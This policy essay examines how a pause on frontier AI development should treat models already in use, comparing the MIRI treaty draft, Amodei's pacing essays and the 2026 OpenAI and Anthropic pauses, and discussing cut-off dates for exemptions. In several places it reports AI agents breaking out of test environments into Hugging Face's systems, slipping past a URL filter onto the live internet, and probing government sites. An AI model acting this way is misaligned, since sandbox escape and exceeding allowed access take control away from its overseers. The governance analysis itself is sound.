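# How a Pause on AI Development Should Treat Models Already in Use

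## Why models already in use need their own rules

A development pause is a rule or agreement that temporarily stops the creation of more capable AI models. More than a billion people already use AI, and when a pause takes effect, existing models will still be answering questions, writing software and running inside other companies' products. Its drafters must decide whether those models stay in use unchanged, stay in use under limits, or are withdrawn. If the pause doesn't address them, they stay in use unchanged.

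### Training, weights and inference

To make an AI model, a developer runs a training program that shows the model huge quantities of text, code and images, checks how well it predicts the next piece, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. After enough repetitions, those numbers, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weight files and enough suitable chips can run the model. Engineers measure training compute, the total arithmetic used in training, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers have used training compute as a rough proxy for how capable a model is likely to be.

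This first stage produces a base model, which developers then train further. This post-training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which change the model's weights. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

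Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. It doesn't change the weights, but the amount can vary enormously. An operator can run one copy or a hundred thousand, and can let a model work on a task for seconds or days.

A pause that covers only new base models would miss many capability gains. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power while it produces an answer. The report classes both as "post-training", but a drafter should probably treat them separately. Refinement produces new weights and extra computing power does not, so a rule about training will cover only refinement.

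### Where deployed models run

A deployed model is a trained model in use, and a model can be in use without any public release.

A hosted model, the familiar kind, runs on computers that its developer or a cloud partner controls. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface, and the operator can refuse a customer, add a filter or switch the model off. Several companies may share the work of running the model and providing it to users. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has separate terms for developers, inference providers (services that host and run models) and deployers (organisations that serve models or applications to end users). An order that binds only the developer could fail to cover the company that runs the model.

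Some hosted models are open only to selected customers. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in mid-2026 US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model and split it into restricted tiers. A model like this already has customers who depend on it, but most outsiders cannot examine it.

Models that only their developer uses are the easiest to overlook. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and given to some of the company's staff. They ran into new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Later the same month, the company disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One was the newly released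 GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, according to Nolan, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Rules that covered only released models would not have applied to the prototype. Companies' own rules can also have gaps. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

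Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. A government can order the developer to remove the download and large hosting companies to stop running their copies, but it cannot get back the copies on other people's machines. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports a fear among US laboratories and policymakers that open-weight models from China are closing the gap and putting advanced capabilities beyond any one company's or government's control. Limits and recalls work properly only on hosted models, and drafters who forget this will promise more control over open-weight models than a rule can provide.

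### Pausing and pacing

Pacing means slowing the rate at which models become more capable, without stopping their progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out a version in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under it, companies take enough time to safeguard their models and align them (make them behave as their developers intend), and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had sounded more open to a pause in June, when it said the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself.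 Critics aren’t convinced*.

Rules for existing models matter more in a pause than under pacing. During a pause, the models that exist on the first day remain the best available until the last, so a developer that wants a better product has to improve one of them. Under pacing, developers keep releasing new models and retiring old ones as usual. Pacing still has a milder form of the same problem, because a developer on a slow schedule for new models has good reason to get more out of its current one.

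Both ideas entered the industry mainstream in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the companies that build the most capable models. One version of its web page lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In early August, Willison (2026) quoted a figure of 1,324. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they do not yet ask for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The statement does not address what should happen to models already in use.

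The omission has since become more awkward. OpenAI paused some of its own training in the summer and again in September. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). President Trump, however, said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so a pause by government order did not look close. But a pause can come at such short notice that there is no time to draft a careful exemption. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the September pause came within hours of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) had acted in unexpected ways on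 federal websites.

### How the risk from an existing model can grow

Even if a pause stops everyone from training new base models, the risk from models already in use can still rise, because people can modify them, run them at larger scale, connect them to new tools, and use them to build their successors.

Modification is the most direct route, and OpenAI's conduct is some evidence that it should be taken seriously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that when the company slowed down in the summer of 2026, it suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold afterwards. Those models were still being prepared for release, but the same technique works on a model that customers already have. If the model's weights are open, people outside the developer can use the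 technique too, including to train safeguards away. However, a flat ban on modification would also stop developers from repairing models by retraining them.

People can run a model at larger scale without changing its weights. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a security programme, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this moved the bottleneck in cyber defence from finding flaws to patching them. That total depends on how much people run the model as well as how good it is, and an attacker with the same access could run the same search. Running many copies may also change the kind of risk. Amodei describes the agents in the Hugging Face incident as a swarm that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the success of the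 group. A test of a single copy would be unlikely to reveal such behaviour.

Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if capabilities stay at today's level, but it also thinks that future would give governments and societies the most time to adapt. Wider use of a known model is easier to prepare for than the arrival of an unknown one. That is a reason to prefer a pause with some growth in use over no pause, though how much growth to allow remains an open question.

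Giving a model new tools can matter as much as training it further. OpenAI classed its Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that "with the right tools and access", the model can discover unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. The rating therefore applies to the model together with its connections. The same weights in a chat window, with no internet access and no means of running code, could do far less. OpenAI acted on this distinction after the Hugging Face breach by pausing inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and it estimates that such monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the inference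 being monitored. A customer who connects a model to a payment system or a company network also changes the risk, even if the developer does nothing.

The remaining route is through AI research itself. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the agents on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two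 human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or some $22 an hour.

These are a company's measurements of its own product, and Anthropic attaches caveats to them. Lines of code overstate productivity. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. People disagree about whether AI will soon design its successors unaided, but a pause runs into trouble even if existing models only help develop new ones. If they spend the pause writing training code and running small experiments, their developer will have a stock of improvements when it ends, and part of the delayed progress will arrive at once. The jump would be smaller if most ideas need a test at full scale, because the pause forbids those tests.

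### Exempt, restrict or recall

Exempting existing models would require a grandfather clause, a provision that frees what already exists from a new rule. The clause needs a cut-off date by which a model must have reached a stated stage to qualify. The main argument for an exemption is that people and businesses could keep the tools they have built their work around. It also serves the purpose of the pause. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, and safety researchers will want those models running so they can study them during the pause. But an exemption alone leaves all the routes above open. It also gives developers a reason to rush out unfinished models before the cut-off date.

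Restriction keeps a model in use but limits what people may do with it, for instance by limiting its retraining, computing power, tools or part in AI research. This closes the loopholes, but somebody has to check what happens inside the developer, where much of the retraining and research goes on. A narrow limit can also have wide effects. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Nolan reported that the models went offline for everyone for several weeks.

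A recall is an order or decision either to repair a product already in use and leave it with its users, which is called a correction, or to take it out of use, which is called a withdrawal. A recall suits a model that is already too dangerous on the cut-off date, because a rule that only stops the model from getting worse would leave the existing danger in place. OpenAI carried out a small withdrawal when it deactivated and encrypted the prototype from the Hugging Face incident and restricted research access to it. That was easy because no customer relied on the model and OpenAI presumably held every copy. A popular hosted model would be just as easy to switch off, but its users would find it much harder to do without, including some who use it to find and patch security flaws.

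A single pause can treat models differently. It might exempt older and weaker models outright, limit retraining and tools for the strongest hosted ones, and require a fix for one model with a known defect.

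## What pause proposals and actual pauses have done about existing models

Most pause proposals regulate only the training of new models, so existing models stay in use. The companies that paused some of their own work in 2026 also mostly kept existing models in use. But Dario Amodei has called for reversing unsafe releases, and OpenAI's September pause stopped some inference as well as training.

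### The 2023 letter and the first treaty proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. The request did not cover GPT-4 itself, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. The signatories favoured modifying existing models, since they wanted developers to spend the pause making them safer and more reliable. But they set no limit on these changes and gave no way to tell when an improved GPT-4 would count as more powerful than the original.

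Amodei argued in September 2026 that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, the value of a pause depends partly on which models exist when it starts, because those are the models researchers will have to study.

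Later proposals called for a treaty but still focused on training. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international agreement to pause training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional pause in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Development above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the company's security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

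One advantage of a conditional pause is that nobody has to agree in advance on when the danger begins. But if an audit finds the danger in a model that is already public, an order to pause development would stop work on its successor and leave the model itself in use. To deal with the public model, the institutes would also need the power to restrict or withdraw models.

### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The treaty would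 last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

The treaty would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require permission and supervision. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the developer would report its code, its data and the expected FLOP, inspectors from both the US and China would have to approve the run, and a technical body set up by the treaty could halt it if it found something alarming. Anyone could train below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Post-training would have a separate, lower limit.

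These limits are far below the compute used to train the models people use. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts both over the limit. By 2025 about 30 models, beginning with GPT-4, had passed 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. Because the ban applies to training, all of these models could stay in use, but nobody could lawfully make another like them.

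MIRI's proposal in effect contains a grandfather clause for existing models, though it is unwritten. MIRI says it wants to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications", but none of the fifteen articles includes a test for "safe". One article lets the technical body test new models, but only to update the training thresholds. The body can also halt a run if it sees something alarming, but it has no equivalent power over a model that is already serving customers.

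However, existing models would have to run under inspection. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. Inspectors there would first establish whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. A facility that could not prove what its chips were doing would have to close, which would take its models offline. This is the provision in the summary closest to a withdrawal, and it does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

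The exemption for small clusters is easier to defend for training than for inference. If an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, as a rough estimate, 16 of them need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Running a model that someone else has already trained involves no such wait, so someone with an exempt cluster could run many open-weight models without supervision.

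Keeping existing models in use also makes the ban on new ones easier to break. The chips that serve customers can also train models, so a government that abandoned the treaty could quickly switch them to training. Scher and colleagues consider decommissioning existing chips and the supply chain that makes them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose instead to leave the chips in place and rely on verification and enforcement, in part to preserve the safe use of existing models. People who think verification will fail should probably be less willing to leave the chips in place.

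The treaty's limits on research also affect existing models. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 FLOP, the legal limit, after about two years. The draft therefore restricts research that makes general-purpose models more capable or greatly reduces the computation needed to train them. It permits narrow work such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. A developer that used a lawful existing model to do forbidden research would still break the rule.

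Inspectors would check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections. The team thinks this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, an estimate that assumes humans do the research.

### When existing models are already dangerous

In their draft, Scher and colleagues argue that governments should pause before anyone trains a model with dangerous capabilities, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire them. If governments pause too late, limits on training will not be enough. An existing model might be able to cause catastrophic harm through inference alone, or to substantially automate AI development and so help find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. In either case, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which the team says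 would need "more invasive measures" than those in its own framework.

The 2025 paper said the treaty would probably be sufficient if countries adopted it soon. It also warned that waiting could make the treaty less effective, and pointed to early signs that inference was becoming a way to improve results. Anyone drafting a treaty at the end of 2026 has to ask whether either has already happened.

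The best evidence for harm through inference is in cybersecurity. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI later confirmed the rating, and by 11 September the model was on sale as GPT-6 Astra. The public has therefore been using a model that OpenAI puts in the top risk category for cyberattacks.

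Whether that amounts to catastrophic harm is less clear. Amodei wrote in September that the agents in the Hugging Face incident did minimal economic damage, but that a more capable swarm with the same poor alignment could have been catastrophic. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would put the danger between March and September 2027. This is one executive's forecast, but a one-year pause that began now would still be in force when that period ended. A pause on training might prevent the more capable swarm he fears, but it might not if developers could get the extra capability out of existing models.

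Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects. The concession carries some weight because he considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. But filters, monitoring and limits on who may use a model are all controls on inference. If today's models are acceptable only because companies apply these controls, a pause that regulated only training would depend on companies continuing to do so. Users of open-weight models can leave the controls off.

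The evidence on AI research is stronger. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported that OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, so research is not necessarily four times as fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced a better measure by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

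A doubling would matter for the MIRI treaty. If research on algorithms also went twice as fast, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would fit under the 10^24 limit after about one year instead of two. METR measured progress in capabilities, which is not quite the same as progress in algorithms, and the treaty would forbid much of the research on algorithms. But the ban would also be harder to enforce, because a few people directing thousands of agents could do work that once needed a large laboratory. That would leave fewer people for inspectors to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

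So the second case has probably arrived, and the first has arrived at least for cyberattacks, if one does not rely on safeguards. This leaves the argument for a pause intact, but by MIRI's own reasoning a pause now has to include rules for inference. Enforcement could start at the monitored facilities, where inspectors would already be on site. Telling inference from training is the easier part. It is harder to find out whether a model is attacking a power company or designing a better training algorithm, because that could require looking at customers' conversations and code. Governments that do not trust each other would find this difficult to accept, as would the customers.

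MIRI also describes a gradual route to the treaty. In the first step, the US and China would jointly commit not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The commitment would apply to existing models immediately, and neither country would have to count chips or stop training first. It would be hard to verify, but it is the only part of the plan that deals directly with how governments use the models they already have.

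### Amodei's three essays

Amodei rejects a pause, but he goes further than most of its supporters on models already released. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, valuable products that can kill many people if their makers are careless. He proposed regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others arrive sooner. If a model did not meet high safety standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed".

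The word "reversed" implies a recall. But Amodei's list of what the government should be able to do includes the power to "block or deter deployment", not the power to reverse it. A law based on the list could let a regulator stop a release but not undo one that had already happened. The list does include safeguards that a recall power would also need. It would limit the government's power to the four dangers and protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

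In his September essay, Amodei proposes pacing in three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same continuing access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. None of these steps takes a model out of use. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment. He regards current models as the best material for that work.

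This is a good reason to keep the models running for researchers, but a weaker one to keep them running for everyone, because a safety team can study a model that customers can't use. Researchers do also learn from public use, since some problems appear only when many people use a model for ordinary purposes. Still, the research argument is unlikely to justify a full commercial exemption.

In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit, and pacing. The speed limit would aim to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement, and would include a waiting period before a new model could help with AI research. Pacing, as ABC News quotes him, would involve "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds"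 if safety and security had not improved to match.

Whether the last of these covers existing models depends on what "deployment" means. If deploying a model means releasing it, a model that came out last year has already been deployed, and the rule can't block it. If it means keeping the model in service, the rule would also cover an old model once a new test or better tools showed that it had passed the threshold. Legislation should define the term. The second definition amounts to a power of recall, and companies that accept the first may well resist it.

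Existing models would also remain subject to ordinary law. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Amodei also thinks a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas. Under this approach, a company could still be sued during a pause over what an old model did, even if that model was exempt from the ban on new ones. This would give the company some reason to fix or withdraw a dangerous model without being ordered to. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points but thinks liability alone is not enough because the incentives do not line up.

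Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely. He and MIRI disagree mostly about safety, because they see the competition similarly. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. He wants companies to use some of that lead for safety work, while the MIRI team concludes that such a small lead makes a treaty with China necessary.

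Withdrawing an unsafe model is a smaller loss under pacing than under a halt, because the company can replace it with a better one within months. During a halt that might last decades, no replacement would come, so the withdrawal would be permanent unless the developer could repair the model.

### OpenAI's pauses

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had different views on who should decide the pace of AI development. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, while OpenAI held that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By August, OpenAI was pausing some training on its own. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that the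 company would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

At the beginning of August, OpenAI paused some testing of the unreleased Astra. On 18 August it announced a two-week suspension of reinforcement learning on its latest models. The announcement was partly retrospective, saying that OpenAI had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Condon dates the company's first halt to July, after the Hugging Face disclosure. The limits on inference applied to OpenAI's research clusters. Neither measure required the company to withdraw a product.

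By September OpenAI was short of computing power to serve its customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. A company whose released models are in such demand could use any chips freed by a training pause to run those models. A pause on training can therefore increase inference unless the rules limit inference too.

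The September pause was wider. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in the filter that limited which internet addresses it could look up, got onto the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system for further weaknesses by attacking it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

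Read literally, "inference with tool-use" could include a paying customer's use of Astra to browse the web. OpenAI almost certainly meant its own research, because the fault was in a training environment and switching off tools for customers would have disabled much of the product when demand was high. But a statute with the same phrase would probably end up in court, so a rule on inference has to state whose inference it covers.

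On 28 September, OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The delay did not affect the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which had been public for some weeks. Customers kept the older model because the newer one was worse in an important respect. This was a sensible result, and a blanket order to suspend the whole Astra family would have prevented it.

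The episode also changed what OpenAI expects before training can continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argues that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's safety case for the failed run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, the company stopped the run. These guidelines are about training, but the same could reasonably be asked of a model in service, whose safety also depends on assumptions that can fail.

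### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic planned its slowdown, and no incident prompted it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic would use the time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. It was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

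The same essay disclosed two measures closer to models in use. Anthropic had held back general releases of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. It had also limited the internal deployment of one frontier model until it could do more testing. The second measure restricted a deployed model, since staff were using the model or about to, and the public would not have known about it without Amodei's essay.

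Anthropic withdrew none of its public models, and business customers could keep building products. According to Rojas, the company's newsroom on 1 December still listed Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November, as its newest models. Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also remained available. Investors seemed untroubled. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

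Anthropic also continued its smaller research projects during the pause, and Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The company thus acknowledges that improvements can accumulate during a pause.

### Proposals and pauses compared

In all three company pauses, the developer stopped training first and restricted its own staff or research systems before changing a public product. In two of the three, it also held back releases.

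The companies' practice is a poor guide for a long pause. Their pauses lasted between eleven days and a couple of months, and leaving a known product in service for that long is a small risk. Over several years, the risk from the same models could grow. The companies also had their own revenue at stake in the decision.

| Proposal or pause | Exemption for existing models | Modification | Inference | Recall |
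|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Implied | Encouraged, to make models safer | No limit | No provision |
| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | Implied, because the ban covers new training | Ceiling on post-training | Allowed, but in monitored facilities above 16 H100-equivalents | No provision in MIRI's summary |
| Amodei, June 2026 | None stated | No specific limit | No specific limit | Unsafe releases "blocked or reversed", but the listed power only blocks or deters |
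| Amodei, November 2026 | None stated | Training blocked past capability thresholds if safety lags | Wait before new models assist AI research | Depends on the meaning of "deployment" |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Released models stayed in use | Reinforcement learning paused on latest models | Some tool use paused in research clusters | None as part of the pause |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Not stated; customers probably unaffected | Training of most capable models paused | Tool use paused for most capable models | None reported; one new release delayed |
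| Anthropic, November 2026 | Released models stayed available | Next pretraining run delayed; smaller research continued | Internal use of one model limited | None |

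## Writing an exemption: the cut-off date, the conditions and the expiry

Most pause proposals exempt existing models only by implication. This leaves hard cases, such as a model that finished training last week and that only its developer's staff have used, to whoever enforces the ban. A written exemption should state what stage a model must have reached and by what date, what conditions its developer must meet, and when the exemption ends.

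### Which stage counts

A developer typically finishes training a model, gives it to staff, offers it to selected customers and then opens it to everyone. These steps can be weeks or months apart, and a clause that exempts "existing models" could mean models that have reached any one of them. The choice of step matters most for the strongest models, because laboratories tend to hold those back from public release.

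Suppose a pause had taken effect on 15 August 2026, when OpenAI was testing Astra and had just said it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. If the exemption required general release, Astra would not have qualified, and OpenAI's customers would have kept GPT-5.6. If it required only internal use, Astra would probably have qualified. OpenAI could then have put it on sale in September, as it actually did, and kept selling it throughout the pause.

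Each test also gives developers a different reason to hurry.

| Stage required by the cut-off date | Stronger models still in the laboratory | Likely form of the rush |
|---|---|---|
| Training finished | All exempt, including prototypes | Cutting training runs short |
| Internal use | Exempt once staff use them | Giving staff early access |
| Limited release | Exempt only if outside customers have them | Signing up a friendly customer |
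| General release | None exempt | Releasing models before testing is complete |

An exemption for models that have finished training by the cut-off date is easy to manipulate, because training has no clear end. A developer can stop at the base model or keep applying reinforcement learning for months, so it could declare a half-finished model complete the day before the cut-off. The exemption would also cover models that nobody meant to release, such as the prototype involved in the Hugging Face incident. Its main merit is that it gives developers no reason to release a model early.

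Internal use is hard for outsiders to check, and a laboratory could qualify a model by giving it to ten employees. It could then use the model for AI research throughout the pause without the public knowing the model existed. A test based on limited release would at least involve someone outside the company, and it would let organisations that use Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find security flaws keep doing so. But the clause would need a minimum, perhaps several independent customers who had used the model for a month.

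General release is the easiest test to enforce because anyone can see whether a model meets it. But it would penalise developers for delaying a release on safety grounds in the last weeks before the cut-off. If a pause had been due on 1 October 2026 under this test, and OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds three days earlier, it could not have released the model until the pause ended, and its safety staff would have found the delay much harder to defend.

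The EU's AI Act covers systems and models that a company has placed on the market or put into service, and a company can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use. Article 2(8), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before that point. This is reasonable in a product safety law, because a model that later reaches the market must then meet the rules. But if the drafters of a pause copied both provisions, an unreleased model would miss the exemption and also fall outside the ban, as long as its laboratory used it only for research. The laboratory couldn't sell the model, but it could use it to build a successor.

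A better rule would probably drop the single test and let each model stay at the stage it had reached. A public model would stay public, a model with selected customers would stay with them, and an internal model would stay inside the company under rules on what staff may do with it. A model that had only finished training would go into secure storage. Developers would still want to release models early, since a public model earns far more than a stored one, but a model that missed general release would not be lost to safety researchers.

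This approach needs a way for an unreleased model to replace the one on sale, because the unreleased model is sometimes safer. The regulator could allow a swap if the developer shows that the newer model is safer and takes the older one out of service. The approach also freezes the ranking of companies on the cut-off date, which the companies that are behind will resent. Letting them train up to the level of the best exempt model would be fairer and might make a treaty easier to agree on. But inspectors would then have to judge how capable a model was becoming during training, which is much harder than checking that nobody is training at all.

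Whatever stage the drafters choose, the exemption should cover a particular set of weights rather than a product name, because companies reuse names, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer could identify an exempt model by giving the regulator a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the weight files. Changing even one number in the files would change the hash. A hash deposited on the cut-off date would prove that the files existed by then, but not that anyone had tested them.

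### What happens when people see a deadline coming

Advance notice of a rule gives people time to prepare for it, but also time to act before it takes effect. American truck buyers have several times bought early to avoid tighter emission standards. These standards made new diesel engines more expensive but did not apply to trucks already on the road, so a haulier who bought in time could keep the cheaper engine for the life of the truck.

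Lam and Bausell (2007) studied heavy truck production in the United States and Canada from 1992 to 2003, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) brought forward the standards planned for 2004. Production rose by 20–23% in the six months before the compliance date. They thought demand for the older engines might explain the rise, along with other uncertainties in the industry at the time.

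Estimates of the rush to buy trucks before the 2007 standards differ by about a factor of two. Smith and Lockridge (2007) reported in *2007 Truck Market* that industry analysts put it at around 55,000 trucks, and that dealers had also stocked up on the older technology. NADA, the American dealers' association, cites a consultancy's survey that put it at 104,077. The association was arguing that such rules distort the market, so it had reason to prefer the larger number.

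Some researchers doubt that the effect was important. ERM (2022), an environmental consultancy, compared monthly data for heavy vehicles with data for cars and light trucks, and found no evidence that early buying affected manufacturing employment around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. An analyst at ACT Research, which follows the truck market, dismissed the study as nonsense, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says 'No Evidence' of Truck Prebuys* (2022). Buyers could still have rushed without affecting employment, because factories can meet a temporary surge with overtime and dealers can sell from stock. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) found that sales spiked just before new standards took effect and slumped afterwards, which suggests that many buyers had only moved a purchase forward by some months.

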